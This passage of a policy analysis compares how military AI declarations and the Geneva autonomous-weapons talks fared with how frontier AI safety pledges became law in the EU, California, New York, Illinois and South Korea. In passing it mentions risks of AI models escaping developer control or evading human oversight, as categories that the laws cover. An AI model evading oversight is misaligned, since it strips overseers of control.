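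Even so, the declarations were probably not the cause. The committee's text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the review process comes from the directive. Liang attributes the senators' sudden interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy, such as Hegseth's January order. There is no sign that the senators worked from the Pathways, and an engineer or lawyer asked how to investigate a mistaken air strike would think of keeping records without it.

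The bill's prospects were uncertain. The House committee's version is shorter and mostly tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### What most states wanted from the Geneva conference

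The move to a treaty depended on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had been preparing a text since 2024. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and it left open whether the instrument should be binding.

Bruun and colleagues explain that a two-tier structure had growing support in the experts' drafts. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those that can't tell soldiers from civilians. They would allow others with restrictions, such as limits on where and for how long they can operate. Governments still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

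Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the legal news site Jurist. Some of the states counted as open to one might refuse the final text, so the number of firm supporters may be lower. A dozen states wanted to finish within one year instead of two.

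The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must also consider states' defence interests. Under the consensus rule, either country could block the proposal by objecting.

### How the mandate became weaker

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks later moved behind closed doors. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reported how the central sentence changed during the week.

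| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
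| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty had already given up the word "protocol" by Saturday morning, so the text no longer promised a binding result when Russia made its last objections. Russia still reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised it to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected a tactic, though the delegation may really have lacked that authority.

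Under the final mandate, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide on its legal force only after that, so they could spend two years writing precise limits and then adopt them as another voluntary text. With that undecided, some governments may agree to stricter wording in the hope that it won't bind them, while others may refuse any strict wording in case it does.

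### Progress or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The Swiss government and its ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. They had an interest in presenting the conference as a success, but the change in mandate supports them to some extent. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument itself, with an end date.

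Stop Killer Robots called the conference's result a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such negotiations to begin in 2026, a goal the conference failed to meet. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year while armies use the weapons.

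The conference created no legal duty and left Russia and the United States able to block one in 2028, so critics have the stronger case that the rules did not become binding. Supporters are right that the talks did not collapse, which would have left the CCW without any process on these weapons. The value of keeping the talks going depends mostly on whether either country changes its position.

Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The General Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote, and groups of states negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN in 1997 and 2008. A treaty made either way would probably not include Russia or the United States at first. Before the conference, Just Security predicted that a weak mandate would lead to loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly, and that states would then be unlikely to agree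 to a second formal process on military AI in general.

### Whether the declarations influenced the CCW text

REAIM and the CCW talks have some personal and institutional links. The Netherlands co-founded REAIM, and a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, has chaired the CCW's expert group and introduced its working draft. Many of the same officials presumably attend both sets of meetings. Ideas could pass between the two through these links, but the links don't show which way they went.

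The declarations appear to have borrowed wording from the CCW, most clearly on human responsibility. In 2019 the CCW's expert group agreed that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Five years later, REAIM's Blueprint for Action stated that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".

The central phrase in the current draft, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", is harder to trace. The Blueprint also combines judgment and control, but both words were in use before it. The Pentagon has long preferred "judgment", while many supporters of a treaty ask for "meaningful human control". The chair probably combined the two as a compromise, and he would have had reason to do so without REAIM. The United States does not accept that the law already requires such control and judgment, although its own directive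 contains a similar rule.

Whether a government had endorsed a declaration also did not predict its position in Geneva. Of the seven states that proposed negotiations, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had endorsed the Political Declaration, but Brazil had declined the Call to Action. The United States, which wrote the Political Declaration, and Russia, which endorsed none of the military texts, both opposed a treaty. The CCW process seems to have developed separately from the declarations. It started years earlier and covers only autonomous weapons, and its main disputes would have existed without the declarations.

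The declarations could still influence the experts' working draft before 2028. The draft has sections on accountability and on measures that help armies comply with humanitarian law, which cover much the same problems as the Pathways' recommendations on legal reviews, testing and audit trails. A government that wanted stronger rules could propose the Pathways' wording for these sections. Britain, France and South Korea would find it awkward to oppose wording they have already endorsed, but Russia and the United States have not endorsed it.

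## Whether the frontier AI commitments became binding

The frontier AI summits produced no treaty, but several governments passed laws that require companies to do much of what they had promised in Seoul. By December 2026 such laws were in force in the European Union, South Korea and California, and New York and Illinois were due to follow at the start of 2027. Legislators mostly left out the firmest promise, which was not to release a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds.

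None of the four summit declarations proposed a treaty. Bruun and colleagues describe many of the 2025 talks on AI and security as exploratory, focused on agreeing terms and listing problems rather than on ways to address them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but governments had started work on it before the Bletchley summit. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require anyone to set a threshold for a dangerous model.

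### Five laws on frontier AI

Most of these laws identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California and South Korea.

| Law | Who has the main duties | In force | Distinctive requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | A regulator can demand access to a model or its recall |
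| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations | January 2026 | Companies send their risk-management results to a ministry |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Companies must follow their own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | Companies report serious incidents within 72 hours |
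| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check companies every year |

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its unusual capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market. The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

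According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, often called the digital omnibus, gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it does not appear to have moved the dates for general-purpose models.

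The Act contains little detail on how to assess a systemic risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The think tank interface argues that the Code matters more than the Seoul commitments because it is backed by enforceable law, and companies that choose another way to comply may face closer scrutiny. However, the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

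The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, resembles the Seoul pledges with many of the gaps filled in:

- The Seoul text let each company decide which risks are severe. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
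- Companies still choose their own thresholds, but these must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin in case a test misses something or a safeguard fails.
- In Seoul, a company could simply state that no outsiders took part in its evaluations. Under the Code it must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it searches early and finds none or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.
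- Signatories must report a death involving their model within ten days of learning of the model's role, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

Measure 4.2 of the Code is the closest counterpart to the Seoul promise not to deploy. Signatories will develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, whereas the Seoul text did not expressly require withdrawal. Signatories still judge the risks themselves, but they must normally give the EU's AI Office a report by the time of release, with a detailed justification and the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

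OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. All three had weakened their own pledges to pause, but Measure 4.2 of the Code has no exception based on what competitors do, so they remain subject to a stricter promise in Europe than in their published frameworks. Meta, the fourth company that weakened its pledge, refused to sign.

Mistral also signed the Code, though it had published no safety framework by June 2026. These facts are compatible because signatories must show the AI Office their full framework but only have to publish a summary "as necessary". If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office may hold a framework that the public can't read.

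The EU may struggle to check whether companies comply. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example of good recruitment, as it has hired experts from the leading companies even though it has no regulations to enforce.

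### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

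The company must publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This requirement covers a gap left by ministers in Seoul, who accepted a role only in frameworks for commercially or publicly available models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

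The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls California's law a "very light-touch approach" that requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does not set a level of risk that they must stay below, but the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

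California can now enforce a company's voluntary promise if the company has written it into its framework. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that can guide a beginner through making a deadly toxin, and the company releases one anyway. In 2024 outsiders could only have complained, but now the state can seek a fine. The company would probably break no rule, however, if it first rewrote its framework to allow such a release when a competitor already sells a similar model. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, by which time the model might already be on sale.

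The law may encourage weaker promises, because a company risks a fine for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a permissive one. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause. There is no evidence that the risk of a fine was the reason, and Anthropic had supported the bill. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

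SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract. California therefore could not enforce an SB 53 requirement against an AI company if the requirement strictly conflicted with a term in the company's Pentagon contract.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's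 law.

Large developers must therefore implement, publish and follow a framework in New York as well (Davis Polk, 2026). The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York remains stricter on incidents, which companies must disclose within 72 hours.

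Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law with this requirement. California's legislators considered requiring audits starting in 2030 but dropped the idea to reduce opposition. Without an audit, the public depends mostly on a company's own account of whether it followed its framework. An auditor could compare a particular release with the framework in force at the time, which no summit has done.

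South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit, passed its AI Basic Act that December. The act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size hardly matters to a large developer, although a public finding of non-compliance might.

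The American state laws could be temporary. Pozza, Scott and White note that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state rules with federal legislation. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress passed a weaker national law that overrode the state laws, companies could be freed from many of these duties at once.

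### Which Seoul pledges became duties

The table compares the main pledges with the rules in Europe and in the two states whose laws are most alike.

| Seoul pledge | EU | California and New York | Is it now a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Code signatories give it to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Large developers publish it | Yes, though the EU version is mostly private |
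| Set thresholds for severe risk | Code signatories define measurable tiers | Large developers explain how they define and assess thresholds | Yes, but companies choose the level |
| Do not develop or deploy a model above them | Code signatories proceed only if they find the risks acceptable | Only if the company's own framework contains this promise | Mostly no |
| Report on implementation | Code signatories send the AI Office a report on each model | Large developers publish a report with each new model | Yes |

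Statutes also apply to companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, for example, is subject to the AI Act if it offers a model with systemic risk on the EU market. But the revenue test exempts some signatories from the main American duties. A small company that signed in Seoul and later trains a very capable model might still have made only a voluntary promise to write a framework.

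Public and private reporting differ, but the difference is easy to overstate. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, argues that posting documents publicly ensures greater accountability than filing them with an agency, but concedes that the public versions are less detailed. A journalist can read a framework published under California's law, and the AI Office can request the test results behind a European one. Public and private reporting would work best together, particularly if a regulator noticed that a company's public summary was more reassuring than its private report.

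### How the ban on dangerous releases was lost

Legislators tried to turn the promise not to deploy dangerous models into law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, also by Wiener, which would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down a dangerous model. Newsom vetoed the bill. The New York bill of June 2025 contained a similar ban on deployment, which appears to have been dropped when the governor aligned the act with California's law.

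Newsom's main reasons were that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that California needed rules based on firmer evidence. He then asked a working group of academics and policy experts for advice. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and SB 53 followed many of its recommendations.

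The evidence argument has some force, because there was no agreed test for "unreasonable risk" and a company might not have known whether its release was legal until it reached court. But under SB 53, oddly, a company could conclude that its model gives beginners dangerous help with a virus, report this honestly, and still release the model if its framework allowed it to. A narrower ban might have avoided both problems, for instance one that applied only when a company's own tests showed that its model exceeded a threshold the state had set.

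The EU comes closest to a ban. Signatories to the Code have promised not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, and the Commission can require any provider, including one that has not signed, to restrict or recall a model. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how readily it would use them.

### Whether the summits caused the laws

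The Seoul commitments cannot have shaped the AI Act. EU negotiators agreed on the Act's main content in December 2023, and the member states gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced the commitments.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which attributes the concern to "international approaches" without naming the summit. The declaration came out a month before the EU reached a deal on the Act, so it was probably the source. This is the clearest trace of a summit text in binding law on frontier AI. But a recital imposes no duties, and the EU had been working on rules for general-purpose models before Bletchley.

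Some evidence suggests that the experts, who drafted the Code after Seoul, drew on the pledges made there. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general-purpose AI code* (2024) lists alignment with international approaches among the drafters' guiding principles. The final version also refers to such approaches when it names the four risks, and it mentions the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had called for in Seoul, as a possible source of information about risks. None of the ten commitments in the safety chapter mentions the Seoul pledges, but they follow a very similar sequence of framework, thresholds and a decision on whether to proceed.

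The Seoul text and the Code may instead be similar because both copied what the most careful companies were already doing. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a company first tried one out that September, eight months before the Seoul summit.

California's legislators were more open about relying on voluntary practice. SB 53 includes a finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Wiener's office says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, describes it similarly, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into something the public can enforce.

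None of these documents mentions Seoul. Wiener's office mentions Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and refers to commitments to test models and establish "robust safety and security protocols". The protocols fit Seoul better, since companies agreed there to write frameworks, but the four companies had also made pledges to the White House in 2023, and the office may well have had both sets of pledges in mind. The Assembly committee's analysis lists SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as the bill's inspirations. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit.

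The committee's account of the dangers draws repeatedly on another product of the summits, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The committee used the report to explain how models might help with cyberattacks or evade human control, and why waiting for conclusive evidence could be a mistake. The summits may therefore have contributed more to California's law through this scientific report than through any pledge.

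South Korea's parliament had also considered AI bills for years before the country hosted the summit. Its act provides a legal basis for a national AI safety institute, the kind of body that leaders endorsed in Seoul, so the summit probably influenced at least that part.

The Seoul summit most likely contributed by spreading the use of safety frameworks. A handful of companies had frameworks or were preparing them before the summit, and twelve had published one by the end of 2025. Because most large developers already had frameworks, legislators could require them more easily, and those developers could less easily call the requirement unworkable. Without Seoul, California could still have copied the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a similar law would probably have passed, perhaps later or against more opposition.

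### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A government can also enforce a company's promise without a new AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has long treated a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises a safety framework and ignores it.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned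 that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

Nothing public indicates that the inquiry relies on the Seoul commitments. They could still matter as evidence, because each company publicly accepted them and then published a framework partly to fulfil them. The hard part would be showing that the promise misled customers about something they cared about. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may never have heard of its developer's threshold for biological weapons. A bank that chose a supplier for its safety record would be a better example of a customer who cared. As with SB 53, a vague promise would be harder to enforce than a precise one.

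### Access before release and export controls

The US government's most forceful intervention came in June 2026 and did not rely on any safety pledge. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) cites an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

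The voluntary part is loosely connected to the summits. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to share sensitive details with their home governments where appropriate, and later in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute early access to their models. The 2026 framework extends that practice, though the government could have asked for access without these precedents.

The export controls rest on older powers to restrict sensitive technology, not on the summit commitments, and the government can use those powers whatever a company has promised. The Seoul pledges let each company set its own limits, but in June the government decided in Anthropic's place. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer was therefore less able to predict what would stop a release than under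 its own safety policy.

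## Why the outcomes differed and whether declarations help or delay binding law

Parts of the frontier AI commitments became law but the military commitments did not, probably because a legislature can bind a company without its consent, while a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The declarations themselves seem to have mattered less than either supporters or critics expected. Supporters argue that non-binding texts prepare states for binding law, while critics argue that governments use them as a substitute.

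### The argument that declarations prepare binding law

The supporters' argument has three premises:

1. A declaration attracts states that would refuse a treaty.
2. Those states develop shared practice, for example common ways to test a drone.
3. They come to treat the practice as an obligation, and eventually write it into a treaty or a statute.

El Salvador came closest to making the full argument that declarations help bring about binding law. In its submission to the Secretary-General, printed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), it called binding instruments the ultimate goal but said that the technology was moving faster than international law. It therefore proposed that states start with responsible behaviour and build legal commitments on that.

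Other supporters accept only part of this argument. Kahn's *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024) presented the Political Declaration as a crucial step towards international standards. Two years later, Horowitz and Kahn described REAIM as a bridge between UN diplomats, who often focus on restrictions, and armed forces that are already adopting AI. They fear that without it, diplomats will write rules that don't fit the technology. But they do not claim that shared practice will become a legal duty, and favour measures that reduce risk without constraining states' use of AI.

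RSIS also doesn't assume a binding treaty will follow. It thinks that without one, restraint on armies may depend on norms from processes like REAIM.

### Did reluctant states join?

Israel is an example of a reluctant state that joined. It was not on the first list of endorsers of the Political Declaration in 2023, but it told the UN in April 2025 that it had recently endorsed it. In the same submission, Israel recommended several of the declaration's measures to other governments, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials.

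Joining the declaration did not bring Israel closer to accepting binding rules. In 2024 it abstained on a UN resolution about autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it voted against the next one, which asked states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the first resolution and against the second. Supporters of the declaration could reply that other things had changed. Bruun and colleagues attribute both shifts partly to the new US administration and increased geopolitical tension. A year or two is also a short time for a government to change its position on a treaty.

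A second objection is that most endorsers needed little persuading. CNAS supported the declaration in a Lawfare article but warned that talking only to those who already agree does little to change behaviour. It also saw "real outreach" because some endorsers are not US treaty allies. One of these, Libya, is not a leading developer of military AI.

On the frontier track, Meta accepted the voluntary Seoul commitments and later refused to sign the EU's code of practice. This supports the idea that softer texts attract more participants. But the EU didn't need Meta's signature, because its AI Act applies to any company that offers a covered model there. Attracting reluctant participants matters much more for a treaty, which states can decline to join.

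### Did they build shared practice?

In April 2023, CNAS (2023) warned that the Political Declaration could "easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. The working groups that might have developed common tests stopped when that effort ended two years later.

Some of the practices that endorsers share originated outside the declarations. Singapore announced its own principles for military AI in 2021, and Spain told the UN that its defence ministry's strategy was in line with NATO's 2021 strategy. Armies that buy AI software also have their own reasons to test it. India, which has endorsed neither the Political Declaration nor any REAIM text, is developing a framework to evaluate whether AI for its armed forces is trustworthy.

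Supporters can answer that militaries would still learn faster together, and that other governments can take over from the United States. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could absorb some of the declaration's work helping states build expertise. Before the A Coruña summit, an article in Just Security also suggested that REAIM could fill the gap on practical questions, and that sharing knowledge could lead participants to clarify norms and adopt them as their own. This is plausible, but REAIM would need working groups or something similar between summits.

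Shared practice is easier to find among frontier developers, since twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Companies can also copy one another's weaker practices, such as exceptions to the promise to pause, but even the weaker frameworks describe tests and thresholds that outsiders can compare and legislators can require.

### Did practice become obligation?

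A practice can become customary international law without a treaty if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. Declarations are poor evidence of that belief because their endorsers call them non-binding. An army that tests its drones under the Political Declaration might do so only because it considers testing sensible.

The label "non-binding" could weaken existing law. Duke University's *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) points out that some of the declaration's statements describe existing legal duties, not just good practice. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, thought the declaration accurately reflected appropriate behaviour but worried that states might draw the wrong conclusion from the label. For example, a commander might see obeying humanitarian law when using AI as one "best practice"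 among others. The November 2023 version reduces this risk by stating that military use of AI must comply with applicable international law.

States can write a declaration's voluntary rules into a treaty once enough of them agree, as they did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The military AI declarations have not reached that point, and they have had little influence on the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

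The third premise is better supported on the frontier track, where California required safety frameworks after companies had begun publishing them voluntarily. Critics can object that legislators left out the companies' firmest promise, to withhold a model that is too dangerous. But later laws can go further, as Illinois did when it required the independent audits that California's legislators had dropped.

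### The argument that declarations take the place of a treaty

The critics' argument also has three premises:

1. Declarations satisfy the public demand for action.
2. They spread diplomats' limited time across too many forums.
3. They give powerful states a respectable way to avoid a treaty.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots makes the strongest version of this argument. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), it accused both the Political Declaration and REAIM's Call to Action of resisting momentum towards a treaty. According to Gizmodo, Ousman Noor, then the group's government relations manager, told reporters that the American text was "an attempt to radically undermine" work on a treaty. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch criticised "flawed political declarations" the same week and urged the United States to help negotiate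 new law instead. In A Coruña, Stop Killer Robots (2026) again asked for laws in place of "unenforceable guidelines".

Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, share the concern about forums but do not accuse anyone of using declarations to avoid a treaty. In July 2026 they argued in Just Security that governments had scattered their efforts and risked losing momentum. Egypt, Pakistan and Russia had similarly warned about fragmentation in their submissions to the Secretary-General.

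### Did the declarations reduce demand for a treaty?

Critics had some reason to be suspicious of the timing, because the United States launched the Political Declaration a week before a conference in Costa Rica where Latin American and Caribbean states were expected to call for a treaty. The declaration was also weaker than a proposal the United States had already made at the UN with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. According to Stop Killer Robots, the six countries recognised in that proposal that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited, whereas the declaration prohibits none. A defender could answer that the declaration covers all military AI, including office software, so it was never meant to replace a proposal on weapons.

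Demand for a treaty did not fall after the Political Declaration. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 80 states in favour of negotiating new rules in February 2023 and 98 in November 2026, although the later figure includes states merely open to a binding instrument. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 parties to the CCW that were ready to move towards negotiations, without specifying whether the result should be binding. At least 15 of the 42 were EU members, which had all endorsed the Political Declaration but evidently were not satisfied with it.

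Critics could still say that support would have grown faster without the declarations, or that the declarations reduced pressure inside the countries that mattered most. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them. But governments had other ways to appear active. In a campaign statement, Human Rights Watch (2019) reported growing concern that military powers were using the CCW talks to "placate civil society". If treaty talks can serve that purpose, a government that wants to delay a treaty doesn't need a declaration.

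Voluntary pledges did not stop legislators from regulating frontier AI either. The critics' premise fits the New Delhi summit better, because governments there praised voluntary measures without presenting them as a step towards law. A legislature that did not want to act could cite the summit's declaration as a reason.

### Did they split the forums?

Governments now discuss military AI at REAIM summits, in the CCW and under two General Assembly resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI more broadly. Vestner and Cleobury think so much overlap is unlikely to help states agree on anything close to a binding instrument. They also mention "process fatigue" among diplomats who have had to follow UN working groups on biological weapons, cybersecurity and outer space as well. HCSS adds that uncoordinated initiatives could entrench divisions between groups with different priorities.

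The three states that warned of fragmentation wanted different solutions:

| State | Preferred forum | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | A single new process at the UN | Wants a binding ban on weapons that work without human control |
| Pakistan | Several existing UN bodies, each with its own part of the subject | Wants a binding protocol on autonomous weapons |
| Russia | The CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission | Opposes new binding rules |

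Egypt's warning fits the critics' argument best. Pakistan accepted that initiatives outside the UN could build political will, and its own plan would still divide the work among several bodies. Russia complained that the summits ignored its views and could undermine existing talks, but it also opposes the treaty the critics want. A government can therefore object to fragmentation without wanting faster progress towards law.

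The CCW talks were also slow for years before either military declaration existed, and Egypt itself called their progress "quite minimal". Russia could still have blocked a decision if the calendar had been less crowded. REAIM's defenders would add that its summits bring in companies and other groups alongside governments, which Vestner and Cleobury acknowledge. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that steps to build confidence between nuclear powers can proceed alongside treaty negotiations on AI, and it cites crisis hotlines as a model.

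Frontier AI has at least as many forums as military AI, including the summits, the G7's code of conduct, the UN panel and the Council of Europe's treaty. California still passed a law, because its legislators could act without any of them. Fragmentation is a more serious problem for military AI, since a treaty needs a forum and enough diplomats with time to negotiate it.

### Did powerful states use them to avoid a treaty?

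The United States had a plausible motive for issuing the Political Declaration, since a government under pressure to accept a ban could point to a list of responsible practices it had already adopted. CNAS, which welcomed the declaration, presented it as a positive American vision at a time of numerous calls for an international regime.

But the CCW's consensus rule gave powerful states a more effective way to delay a treaty, which is why many major military powers want the talks to stay in the CCW, according to Vestner and Cleobury. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that some states had kept the General Assembly from starting treaty negotiations and so confined formal work to the CCW. Russia has resisted a treaty without endorsing any of the declarations. The United States became more hostile to UN rules after it suspended its work on the Political Declaration, although the change of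 administration probably explains both.

It is hard to find a state that supported a treaty and lost interest in it after endorsing a declaration. Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed the Political Declaration and still proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026. Critics might argue that a democratic government needs a better public justification than Russia does and that a declaration provides one, which may have been true of the Biden administration.

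No one seriously proposed a treaty at the frontier summits, so governments had little to avoid. Companies could have used the Seoul pledges to argue against legislation in much the same way. Some may have done so privately, but Anthropic, which had signed the pledges, supported California's bill.

### Four explanations for the different outcomes

Neither argument about declarations explains much of the difference between the tracks, so other causes must have mattered more. Each of the four most likely causes has evidence for and against it.

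| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Companies answer to legislatures, while armed forces answer to their own governments | EU legislators regulated AI companies but excluded purely military AI from the same act | The US Congress has imposed reporting duties on the Pentagon about autonomous weapons |
| Companies' frameworks are public, while military practice is secret | California's legislators could see that companies had frameworks but reported unevenly | The Pentagon's rules on approving autonomous weapons are public, yet states have not made them a treaty |
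| Lawmakers could regulate companies without international consensus | California acted alone, while Russia could block a treaty mandate in Geneva | A parliament can also regulate its own army without Russia's consent |
| Great-power rivalry affects weapons more | The United States and Russia both opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, during the Cold War |

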